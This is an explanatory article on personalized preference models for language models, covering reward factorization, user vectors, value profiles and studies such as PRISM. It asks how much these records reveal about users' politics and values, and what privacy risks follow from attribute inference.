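# Personalized preference models as records of individual users' values

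## How a system learns and stores one person's preferences

A personalized preference model is the part of an AI system that records what one user likes and shapes the system's answers to that user. Most are used with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text, then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers. This second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually combines many people's judgments into one standard of a good answer. Personalization adds a separate record for each user.

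A *user model* is any stored information about one user that a system uses to shape its responses. It may be a list of numbers, a paragraph of text, a saved memory or a set of weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The *holder* is the company, agency or person that stores the user model or can query it. People's choices between answers can reflect their politics, morals and temperament, so a record built to improve a chatbot's tone may also reveal much about the person. How much it reveals depends on what goes into it and how the system computes it.

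### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city and gets two answers. One recommends the job in two sentences. The other discusses rent, friends and prospects without recommending either choice. The user clicks the second, and the system saves the question, both answers, the click and an identifier for the user. Records of which response a person chose or rated higher, out of two or more, are called *preference data*. This record doesn't include the user's reason, which might be a liking for detail, a dislike of blunt advice or nervousness about moving.

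A *reward model* turns clicks into scores. It takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number r(x, y), which predicts how much people, or one person, will like the response. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

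Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so different sets of scores can fit the same choices equally well. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one function that scores two options 100 and 50 and another that scores them 50 and 0. A score therefore does not measure an amount of satisfaction, and one user's 50 cannot be compared with another user's 50.

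### One reward function for people who disagree

When many people judge the same pair of answers, the best single set of scores reproduces the share who chose each one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* and call the result majority voting. In an example from Gârbacea (2026), *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats. The fitted probability for the direct answer is 0.6, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 in score. If everyone's taste is firm, the predicted probability is off by 0.4 for each member of the majority and by 0.6 for each member of the minority. Li and colleagues show that the minority always has the larger error, and that this error grows as the majority grows.

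RLHF then trains the chatbot toward the higher score, so if 60% of people prefer direct answers and the rest prefer caveats, it leans toward directness with everybody. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an even split, in which one user prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones. The two styles end up with nearly the same score, so the model is of no use to either user. Poddar and colleagues tested the problem with two simulated users, one who chose the more helpful response and one who chose the more honest. On the pairs where the two could disagree, a single reward model predicted 50% of choices, the same as chance.

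Gârbacea argues for personalization from this failure. Pooled training serves an average user who may not exist, and the errors add up across traits, so a person in the minority on formality, detail and style gets an answer that is wrong on all three. Developers also collect judgments from a few thousand people, many of them Western and English-speaking, and then serve billions. A separate model for each user could help the minority without hurting the majority, and it would let people set their own standards and spare them from rewriting prompts. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized systems on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized text tasks. Gârbacea also uses Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining rankings in voting, but only as motivation, since its formal conditions do not apply to reward models.

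The claim that nobody loses is the weakest part of this case. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the gain depends on how much people disagree. In a set of Reddit summaries, each of the five annotators agreed with the majority vote 81–87% of the time, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well. In one of the two synthetic sets, whose simulated users had opposed tastes by design, personalizing helped a great deal. But fine-tuning a reward model on one user's choices in the synthetic sets lowered its scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. Gârbacea concedes that personalization can bring filter bubbles and manipulation, and proposes fixed safety limits that no individual preference can override.

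Gârbacea counts political ideology, risk tolerance and moral frameworks among the influences on people's choices. If so, a model that fits one person's choices well will have to learn some of them, which is a reason for concern about privacy.

### Reward factorization

The obvious way to personalize is to train a separate reward model on each person's choices. It needs too many of them: more than 500 comparisons from one user, in a test by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their alternative, PReF, assumes that tastes differ along a few dimensions that everyone shares, so that the system has to find out only where a given person stands on each. The *per-user reward function*, a reward model fitted or adjusted to one person's choices, takes this form for user i:

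rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

The function φ is a neural network, shared by all users, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs J numbers. Each person has their own *user vector* λᵢ, which is also a list of J numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the score.

With J = 2, the first function might measure detail and the second informality. Suppose a user has λ = (1.2, −0.8), and answer A scores half a unit higher than answer B on detail and one unit lower on informality. The feature difference is then (0.5, −1), and the score difference is 1.2 × 0.5 + (−0.8) × (−1) = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The predicted probability that this user picks A is σ(1.4), about 0.80. For a second user with λ = (0.3, 0.9), the same answers and the same φ give a score difference of 0.15 − 0.9 = −0.75, and the probability falls to 0.32.

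To learn φ, the system needs many people to judge the same pairs of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues put these judgments in a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair, and a 1 or 0 in each cell to record the user's choice. They then look for the user vectors λ and features φ that make the table most probable. Because λ and φ are both unknown and multiply each other, the search has many false solutions. PReF therefore starts the search from a singular value decomposition of the table, which finds the few patterns that account for most of its variation. Without this starting point, results varied far more between training runs. PReF then refines λ and φ together, with a penalty that keeps the user vectors short.

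Very few public datasets have enough people judging the same pairs, so language models simulated the people. For the first dataset, GPT-4o simulated 84 users, each with two traits from a list that included "verbose" and "informal". For the second, it simulated the participants of PRISM, a survey in which 1,500 real people rated chatbot answers. The shared functions can therefore express only the tastes that GPT-4o simulated. On the PRISM data, using more than six functions brought little improvement.

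A new user is much easier. With φ already in place, only λ is unknown, and ordinary logistic regression finds it. Write dₛ for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one in comparison s. The system picks the λ that minimizes

−Σₛ log σ(λ · dₛ) + (β/2)‖λ‖²

The first term is small when λ predicts the user's choices. The second pulls λ toward zero, which keeps the system from inferring too much from a few clicks. This problem has a single best solution, and the system can solve it again after every answer.

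PReF also decides what to ask. After each answer it computes a matrix

H = Σₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ) dₛdₛᵀ + βI

in which pₛ is the predicted probability of the choice in comparison s and I is the identity matrix. H adds up what the comparisons so far have taught about each direction in the space of features. The factor pₛ(1 − pₛ) is largest at pₛ = 0.5, so a question with a foregone answer adds almost nothing. For a candidate pair with feature difference d, the uncertainty grows with dᵀH⁻¹d, and the best next question has the d that makes this largest. Suppose four earlier pairs all differed by one unit in detail and not at all in informality, with every prediction near 0.5, and let β = 0.1. Then H has 1.1 on its diagonal for detail and 0.1 for informality. The inverse has 0.9 and 10. The next pair should differ in informality, about which the system has so far learned nothing. PReF then generates two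 responses that lie at opposite ends of that direction.

In the tests with simulated users, 15 chosen questions did as well as more than 40 random ones. The user sees an ordinary request to pick the better answer, with nothing to show which trait the two answers are meant to distinguish. Whoever holds the model could use the same method to learn something more private than the user's taste in prose.

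Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to fit the volunteer's vector. For the other 15 prompts, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a personalized answer, the revision of that default that scored highest on the volunteer's own reward function out of a large pool. The volunteers did not know about this division. They chose the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. In the published breakdown, which covers 25 participants, some chose the personalized answer nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent.

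Fifteen clicks, combined with shared functions trained without any real person's choices, were enough to beat a model already tuned to general taste. Because the group was small and unusual, the size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The comparison also doesn't show whether the improvement came from matching individual taste or common taste. If most of these volunteers preferred, for example, livelier answers than GPT-4o's default, a single revised style would have won as well. Giving each volunteer some answers selected with another volunteer's vector would have settled this.

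### Why no single number in the vector has a meaning

It is tempting to read λ = (1.2, −0.8) as "likes detail, dislikes informality". The labels were an invention for the example, and training does not supply any. What training determines is the product λ · φ. Take any invertible J × J matrix R, replace φ by Rφ and λ by R⁻ᵀλ, and the product stays exactly as it was:

(R⁻ᵀλ) · (Rφ) = λᵀR⁻¹Rφ = λ · φ

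In the example, suppose the first function is replaced by itself minus twice the second, and the second stays the same. The feature difference becomes (2.5, −1), and the matching user vector is (1.2, 1.6). The difference in score is still 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4, and every other prediction for this user is also unchanged. But the weight on informality has gone from −0.8 to +1.6, so someone who read only that entry would conclude from the original vector that the user dislikes informal answers, and from the new one that the user likes them.

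Shenfeld and colleagues note this ambiguity and add the penalty on vector length partly to reduce it. The penalty limits the overall scale, but rotating the vectors does not change their length, so infinitely many equally good versions remain. Vectors from separately trained systems therefore cannot be compared entry by entry, even when they describe the same person.

The vector still gives definite predictions when combined with a particular φ, and anyone who has both can compute them. A direction in the space can also have a meaning, even if no single coordinate does. Shenfeld and colleagues found the directions along which the features of responses varied most, collected the responses at the two ends of each, and had GPT-4 describe the contrast. The descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits used to create the simulated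 users.

### Other designs

Several other methods use different mathematics. One of them, variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, uses a second network, the encoder, instead of a regression step for new users. The encoder reads a few of the user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector z, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Given two to eight choices, VPL predicted 75% of the choices of the two simulated users, compared with 50% for the single model. With four simulated users, VPL predicted 61% and the single model 53%. When plotted, the vectors formed clusters that matched the types of user, though nobody had labelled the types.

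*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each user by an ideal point, an idea from the psychologist Clyde Coombs. Answers and users occupy positions in the same space, and a user tends to choose the answer nearer to their own position. Under PReF, more detail always raises an answer's score for a user with a positive weight on detail, whereas an ideal point can represent a user who prefers a certain amount of detail to either more or less. PAL builds each user's point as a weighted average of a few prototype points that all users share, so the individual record consists only of the weights. Political science and psychometrics have long used ideal points to represent people who differ, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out.

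Li and colleagues' method, P-DPO, does not use a separate reward model. It trains a user embedding (another name for a user vector) together with the language model and places it in front of the prompt as if it were extra words. Each embedding is the sum of a generic part, shared by all users, and a personal offset. A user the system doesn't know gets only the generic part. In one experiment, three of ten simulated annotators always preferred the shorter summary. For those three, the trained model produced empty summaries, although the training data contained none. An empty summary best satisfies a consistent preference for the shorter one, so the result is a reason for caution about treating a pattern of choices as a statement of what somebody wants.

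Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep PReF's weighted sum but change the starting point. When a user has given few answers, PReF's penalty holds the vector near zero, so it predicts about 0.5 for every pair. Their method, meta reward modeling, instead learns initial weights that one or a few small corrections can adapt to most people, and training gives extra weight to the users the model fits worst. Lee and colleagues handle sparse data by representing each user as a distribution, which is wide for someone whose choices vary across styles and narrow for someone whose choices are consistent. Their final weights must be positive and add up to one, so the model can record that a user cares little about a quality but not that the user dislikes it.

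All these methods have a smaller advantage when predicting real people's choices. Cai and colleagues tested them on PRISM's original ratings, which cover 1,287 participants with about six conversations each. One shared reward model predicted 64.4% of choices, compared with 64.3% for VPL, 61.5% for PAL and 63.0% for LoRe, a close relative of PReF. Meta reward modeling scored highest, at 65.3%. On Reddit summaries, where training used 100 choices from each annotator, meta reward modeling scored 69.6% and the shared model 67.8%. Half a dozen conversations evidently add little to what common taste already predicts about a person. The large gains come from simulated users, whose tastes are designed to be consistent and are often opposed.

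Newer tests support the same conclusion, with some reservations. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good answers that differ only in whether they meet one user's stated needs. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 75.94% of the time in its best subject area; VPL stayed between 58% and 67%, and PAL was near chance. But the benchmark has only one query per user, so methods that learn from a person's history have almost nothing to learn from. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalized answers. The raters were judging on behalf of somebody else and agreed only moderately among themselves, so the ratings may account for part of the low correlation. The paper suggests that users should judge the answers written for them.

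### Four forms of user model

A vector is the most compact form. The functions Shenfeld and colleagues used with their volunteers, φ, have eight outputs, so the system stored everything it had learned about a person as eight numbers. A reader can't interpret these numbers on their own, but anyone who also has φ can use them to score any text on that person's behalf, including text on subjects the person never raised. Each user has their own vector, but φ is learned from the choices of everyone in the training set. If the user was among them, deleting the vector does not remove their contribution to φ.

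A text profile describes the user in sentences, written either by the user or by a language model working from past behaviour. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, describes PLUS, a method that learns written summaries of preferences and feeds them to a reward model. Anyone with access to the file can read a profile. It is also easy to move between systems, because any language model can use it and it doesn't depend on other users' vectors or a shared φ. However, a profile can hold only what words capture. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a written persona raised a judging model's accuracy only from 62.42% to 64.02%. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave a model the instructions that PRISM participants had written for themselves, its answers beat the default 61.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for PReF after ten choices. An AI judge played the participants in both comparisons, so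 the results show that choices can hold more than a self-description but don't establish that this is true for real people.

Saved memory keeps facts and pieces of past conversations from one session to the next. The system retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. This is the form that the public is most likely to encounter. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the products that have adopted it. A memory can contain the user's own words about an illness or a divorce without recording any preferences, and anyone who gains access to it can read it directly. They cannot fully predict the system's behavior from it, because that depends on which entries the system retrieves. The entries are specific to each user, but all users share the language model and the retrieval software.

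Preferences are hardest to inspect when they are stored in a model's weights. A developer can train a small add-on to the network for each user, called an adapter, and load it when that user signs in. *User as Engram* (2026) proposes storing each user's memory as local edits to the model's parameters. With either method, all users share the base model, and only the adapter or edit is specific to one person. Because the weights contain no sentences to read or short list of numbers to compare, someone has to run the model and study its answers to find out what they hold about a person. In practice, this limits inspection to people who can run the model.

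Sharing information across users can also make a model less accurate for unusual users. One of the eight simulated users in Dong and colleagues' comparison agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A reward model trained only on that user's choices predicted them well. A shared model with user embeddings was the most accurate method on average, but it was only partly successful at predicting this user's choices. The kinds of model that need the fewest clicks from a user rely on information from other people, and they work best for users who resemble those people.

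A single product can combine all four. Gârbacea expects the best systems to put immediate context in the prompt and train long-term preferences into the model. A user of such a system could open the text profile and correct or delete it without changing the vector and adapter derived from the same conversations.

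## What a preference model says about a person's values

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether schools should require measles vaccination. One answer defends the requirement, the other defends parents' right to refuse, and the user clicks the second. The system has recorded which of these two answers the user chose for this question. That choice doesn't guarantee an opinion the user would also hold outside the chat. The user may favour the requirement but have found the first answer condescending, in which case the click reflects a preference about style.

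A value is more general than an opinion. Someone who puts individual liberty above collective safety will tend to apply that priority to seat belts as well as vaccines. They endorse the priority if they would stand by it after thinking it over. Demographic traits, such as age, religion or country, are facts about a person that may correlate with their values and opinions. Researchers often count party affiliation as a demographic trait.

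Developers fit a per-user reward function only to the user's choices in context. The function contains information about the user's opinions or values only if they influenced those choices, so anyone who reads them from the function is making an inference. The quality of that inference depends heavily on the options the user was choosing between.

### Value profiles written from ratings

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) describes a system of two language models that infers a person's values and states them in words. The encoder, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the best version, receives some of the person's judgments and writes a *value profile*, a short description of the values that would explain those judgments. The decoder, a smaller model, receives the profile and a new question, and estimates how likely the person is to choose each answer. The researchers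 trained only the decoder, partly to keep the encoder's descriptions readable.

To measure what a description is worth, they trained one decoder with it and another with no information about the person, and tested both on people whom neither had seen in training. The usable information is the drop in the average loss:

I = average of [−log p(answer | question)] − average of [−log p(answer | question, profile)]

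Suppose the uninformed decoder gives a person's actual answer a probability of 0.5 and the decoder with the profile gives it 0.7. The profile then lowers the loss by 0.336, from 0.693 to 0.357. A decoder given the person's past answers instead of the profile might assign 0.75, which would lower the loss by 0.405 from the same baseline. In that case, the profile would have kept 83% of the usable information in the answers. Demographic traits can be measured the same way and compared on the same scale.

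The tests used six datasets:

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Questions from a US opinion survey | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity in chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether an action is moral | 4,500 (values, not people) | 199,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Opinions in the UK | 259 | 3,100 |
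| PRISM | Chatbot answers | 1,400 | 8,000 |

On the four large datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the usable information. Five of the six datasets include demographic data, and in four of those the profiles held more information than all the demographic traits together. The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation alone predicts a lot. Combining profiles with demographics usually worked best, so each held information that the other lacked. ValuePrism differs from the other datasets because its "raters" are values, rights and duties. Its result shows that a language model can apply a value once someone has described it, but doesn't show whether a model can identify a person's values.

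A written profile also works on questions the person never answered. Asked whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty. When the profile stressed the collective good, it gave "moral" 3% and "immoral" 94%. When the researchers showed another language model two profiles and two such predictions, it matched them correctly 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset. The predictions evidently depend on the words in the profile, and anyone who has the profile can use it to predict an answer to any moral question.

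### Where the groups follow politics

Sorensen and colleagues took 100 profiles and computed how well each one predicted each person's answers. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that together predicted everyone's answers best, and grouped people by which of these profiles suited them. Although the procedure used no demographic data, on OpinionQA it produced one group almost entirely of people who called themselves conservative and another mostly of people who called themselves liberal. Four such groups predicted answers better than grouping people by declared ideology. Two groups kept 51% of the usable information, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person.

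On DICES, dividing raters into two groups kept 60% of the information, but the groups had little to do with demographics. One group had a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow idea of what counts as toxic, while the other reacted strongly to negativity and possible harm. With four groups, each demographic category was spread almost evenly across them. The record still describes a disposition, arguably a moral one, but nobody could use it to guess a rater's country or age.

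The OpinionQA groups show that ideology emerges from political answers without anyone labelling it. But the survey asks people directly about politics and society, so the result doesn't show that ideology also emerges from clicks on chatbot answers. PRISM is the only one of the six datasets that consists of such clicks, and its groups differed over matters like "Appreciates simplicity" and "Appreciates nuanced and comprehensive answers". PRISM was also one of the two small datasets, on which the results were noisy. Still, the same method produced a record of political views from the survey answers and a record of reading tastes from the clicks.

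### Values taken from a questionnaire

A system can ask users about their values instead of inferring them. The system in Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, stores 19 scores for each user, one for each value in a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. These include values related to independence, security, achievement, power and care for others. Schwartz treats none of them as good or bad in itself, and people differ in how they rank them. The scores come from a 57-item questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a scale from 1 to 6. The system averages the items for each value and subtracts the respondent's overall mean, so a negative score marks a value the respondent rated below their own average. The researchers surveyed 959 people in the United States and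 tested the system on 152 of their profiles, chosen to be as different from one another as possible.

When the user asks a question, a language model rates the relevance of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies this rating by the user's score for that value. For example, a user who scores 1.1 for independence, 0.6 for care and −0.9 for security might ask about a job in another city. If independence and security have a relevance of 1 and care has 0.5, the products are 1.1 for independence, 0.3 for care and −0.9 for security. The system then instructs the chatbot to favour independence and care, the two highest, and to give little weight to security.

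Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked whether the values in the answers had the same order of importance as those in the user's profile. The correlation was 0.13 without personalization, and it stayed at 0.13 when the model was given the user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. It rose to 0.29 with the full profile, to 0.37 when the relevant values were selected, and to 0.52 when adapters trained for each value were added. However, a language model did the scoring, and human readers noticed a much smaller difference. On a six-point scale, they rated the selected values only 0.19 points higher in answers that used selection alone than in ordinary answers.

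Here, whoever holds the file doesn't need to interpret it, because it lists what the user said about their own priorities. All the profiles came from the questionnaire, so the experiment provides no evidence that a system could infer the same 19 numbers from clicks. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think deployed systems might try this. They call value profiles sensitive personal data and consider informed, revocable consent a precondition, whether a system asks for the values or infers them.

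### Turning choices into principles

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, the constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead infers the principles from recorded judgments. A language model proposes rules that would explain each recorded choice between two answers, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining rule to all the recorded pairs. The method discards rules that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs or fail to predict the choices, and the best of the rest form the constitution.

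The method can be used on one person's choices, but the evidence for this is limited. Findeis and colleagues picked two users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, because their preferences differed. One had made 9 choices and the other 12. The method produced three principles for each user, which helped a model reproduce that user's choices but not the other's. There were too few choices to hold any back for testing, so the principles were tested only on the choices used to derive them. Findeis and colleagues also warn that different constitutions can fit the same data equally well, and that none can be taken to reconstruct a person's actual reasoning.

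Even a good list of principles is an incomplete record, because predictions also depend on how the principles are combined. Suppose a user's list has three: prefer answers that respect individual choice, prefer answers that mention risks to others, and prefer shorter answers. In the vaccination example, the first principle favours the answer about parents' rights. The second favours the answer that defends the requirement, and so does the third if that answer is shorter. A majority vote then predicts that the user will pick the defence of the requirement. A rule that follows whichever principle has been most accurate in the past may predict the opposite.

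*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how often predictions depend on the executor, the procedure that turns principles into a decision. With the same principles, a language model and a majority vote made the same prediction only 73% of the time, where two coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. Agreement between other pairs of executors ranged from 67% to 84%. When different language models applied the same single principle to the same pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for one model asked repeatedly. Better-written principles raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78%.

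These principles came from whole datasets, in which many people disagree with one another. One person's choices might be more coherent, but a dozen choices also provide less evidence of how the principles combine. Two companies could hold the same readable file about someone and reach opposite conclusions about that person's views on vaccination.

### How little individual data adds

PReF's interpretable dimensions were mostly about style, but they matched the style traits of its simulated users. They are therefore weak evidence that other people's preference models don't contain much about politics.

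Real people provide a better test. The PRISM participants, who came from 75 countries, wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. They then rated answers in conversations about anything they liked, about their values, and about controversial subjects. Nearly two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of them, born in 52 countries, for *PRISM-X*, to compare four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second was trained further on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third was trained on the same ratings plus a user embedding for each participant, using the P-DPO method of Li and colleagues. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt.

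Participants preferred the opening answer from the model with embeddings in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, the ordinary model in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. The embedding model's lead over the pooled model was of borderline statistical significance, and in ratings of whole conversations it was about 1.5 points out of 100. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general like. The prompted model did badly partly because its answers were shorter. It was also a small model with a simple prompt, so its result is weak evidence against the memory features in commercial chatbots.

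The embeddings could contain a lot about a person even if they improve the answers only slightly. Each participant had ten weights on components that everybody shared, and the instructions limited answers to about 50 words. A weight could separate religious participants from atheists and still barely change a 50-word answer about stress. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the embeddings hold preferences that go beyond length, do not follow demographic categories and are hard to put into words, because the model with embeddings kept part of its lead over the ordinary model after they adjusted for length. The remaining lead could also come from training on other people's ratings. Trying to predict participants' religion or politics from their ten weights would settle the question.

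Participants found it more acceptable for a model to learn from their ratings of answers (about 73 out of 100) than from psychological characteristics such as mood and personality (about 50). If ratings reveal character, a person can't let a model learn from their ratings without also letting it learn about their character.

### What people ask for and what they reward

Stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are what their choices imply. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the two for 1,396 PRISM participants, who had said in advance how much various qualities of an answer mattered to them. The researchers first measured each quality in the text. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalized words. By these measures, participants who said they cared more about a quality did not reliably reward it more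 (the average effect was 0.09 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25). When the researchers instead measured a quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, people who said they cared more about it did reward it more, by 0.93 points on average.

People think about what they want in terms of qualities such as helpfulness, while a reward model learns from text, and the two correspond only loosely. A mismatch between them therefore doesn't simply mean that people are wrong about what they want. Length had the strongest influence on ratings, although it wasn't included in the survey. An answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.6 points higher out of 100. A high rating for a long, well-argued defence of a policy may therefore reflect the length of the answer rather than support for the policy.

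Survey participants also rated the statement that it is important for an AI to reflect "my values or cultural perspectives". It averaged 54 out of 100, the lowest of the seven qualities in the analysis, while helpfulness averaged 90. When participants later explained their choices, they gave values an average rating of 67 as a reason. Values may play a larger part in people's choices than they expect, although the later question let participants mark values as not applicable, and many did.

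Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, above all in how much they reward length, but individual tastes were hard to estimate reliably. When they split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated that person's tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates barely correlated (0.02 on average). Participants had a median of six conversations each. Adding personal information to a model of general taste raised its accuracy on new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model of general taste raised it by 1.11. People also rewarded length more and punished refusals less in conversations about controversial topics.

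It is less clear whether six conversations are also too few to show a person's politics, because none of the twelve features in the analysis recorded which side of an argument an answer took. Two clicks could reveal a person's side on abortion even if the data were too noisy to estimate how much weight they give to length.

People are not fully consistent even over a few minutes. In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked the four models after the same conversations, and their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one in 69% of cases. Signs of attention, such as which model a person wrote to first, matched their declared favourite only 30–39% of the time. A system that learns from behaviour instead of explicit choices may therefore build a rather different record of the same user.

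### Cases in which choices mislead

Some errors do not go away with more data. In PReF, the best-fitting user vector satisfies

λ = (1/β) Σₛ (1 − pₛ) dₛ

with the same symbols as in PReF's fitting formula. The vector is a weighted sum of what the user picked over what they passed up. Reasons, dates and the identity of whoever was at the keyboard do not enter into it.

Two people may reject a plan to ban cars from the city centre for different reasons. One objects to the state telling people how to travel. The other supports strict regulation but thinks this ban would hurt poor commuters most. If they make the same choices on the same pairs of answers, the formula gives them the same vector, however many pairs there are. Text profiles have the same problem. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values can explain the same ratings and that the encoder may then pick one arbitrarily.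 A libertarian and a social democrat could therefore both be described as libertarian in their profiles. To tell them apart, the system would need a question on which their reasons lead to different answers, such as whether to support a ban that comes with free buses for people on low incomes.

A conservative who wants to hear the best case for the other side will click on progressive arguments, and the fitted model will represent this as a preference for progressive arguments. The user is choosing whatever challenges their own view, but the data doesn't include that view. Such users may not be rare, since PRISM participants gave an average importance of 76 to answers that summarize multiple viewpoints, compared with 54 for answers that reflect their own values. Users who write their own profiles can state this wish in a sentence, which makes the profile more accurate on this point than click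 data, however much is collected.

When two people share an account, the user vector is a sum over both people's choices. If they disagree about politics and use the account equally, their contributions roughly cancel, leaving the vector's political value near zero. The model then predicts about a 50% chance of either choice in every political pair, as it would for one person with no political leaning. A method that represents each user as a distribution, like that of Lee and colleagues, might show a wide spread instead, but one person with changeable tastes would produce that too. Saved memories may also record one person's illness or religion as the other's.

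A preference model that weights all choices equally is slow to reflect a change of mind. Suppose a user picked answers in favour of the death penalty 20 times, then changed their mind and picked opposing answers 5 times. If the pairs are otherwise alike and regularization is weak, the model still gives a probability of about 0.8 that the user will choose the answer in favour. That probability falls below 0.5 only after the user has picked opposing answers more than 20 times. A developer can prevent this by giving old choices less weight, but doing so also weakens the model's record of tastes that have not changed.

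How often people change is only partly known. In PRISM-X, 92% of returning participants agreed that what they had written about AI behaviour in 2023 still held. When given the chance, 46.8% edited the text, mostly in small ways, even though daily chatbot use in the group had risen from 5% to 32%. But they had written about qualities such as politeness, accuracy and neutrality, and it is easy to agree with one's own earlier words. These figures measure how stable people's wishes for a chatbot are, and don't show how stable their political convictions or choices between answers are.

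### Which questions make the record political or moral

The formula for the user vector also shows when it can record a person's politics. Since λ is a sum of differences between answers, a comparison adds information about a political dimension only if the two answers differ on it. Someone who spends a year asking about spreadsheets can leave a detailed record of how they like things explained without making any political choices. The shared functions must also contain the political dimension, which requires that people in the training data disagreed about it. This is a reason to be cautious about simulated data. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, it steered towards subjects like remote work and universal basic income, while only the real people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, and Israel and Palestine.

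A record therefore becomes political when a user chooses between answers that take different sides on a contested public question. One such choice is weak evidence of the user's politics, because tone or length may explain it. The evidence is much stronger if the user takes the same side on immigration, taxes and policing when choosing between answers of similar length and tone. Those choices resemble replies to an opinion survey, and the OpinionQA groups show how readily such replies reveal ideology.

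A preference model can pick up a user's moral values more easily than their political views, because the user doesn't have to bring up anything controversial. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that 25% of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values. Questions about what is offensive or harmful work in a similar way, and on DICES they revealed people's tolerance but not their background. A user who never mentions politics can still leave a record of their moral values by asking whether to report a dishonest colleague, or whether to turn down a job abroad to look after a parent, and then choosing between two answers that weigh the competing values differently.

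## Inferring sensitive attributes from ratings and user vectors

*Attribute inference* means predicting a trait a person did not disclose, such as party or religion, from other data about them. Suppose a company holds user vectors for a million people, and a few thousand of them answered a survey question about their religion. The company can look for a pattern that separates the vectors of religious respondents from those of other respondents, then use it to predict whether the remaining users are religious.

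Attribute inference predicts a fact about a person, whereas in disclosure the person supplies it. If a saved memory records that a user goes to Mass on Sundays, no prediction is needed. Attribute inference also has to be more accurate than guessing from the base rate, the share of people who have the trait. If 90% of users are Christian, labeling every user Christian is right 90% of the time without using any vectors.

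In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers the text from which a system computed a vector, such as a question about chemotherapy. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) attributes the extraction of training text to memorization, meaning that the model has stored the text. Attribute inference, by contrast, needs only a correlation, so it can work even when nobody ever recorded the trait, and deleting a "religion" field from the database doesn't stop it.

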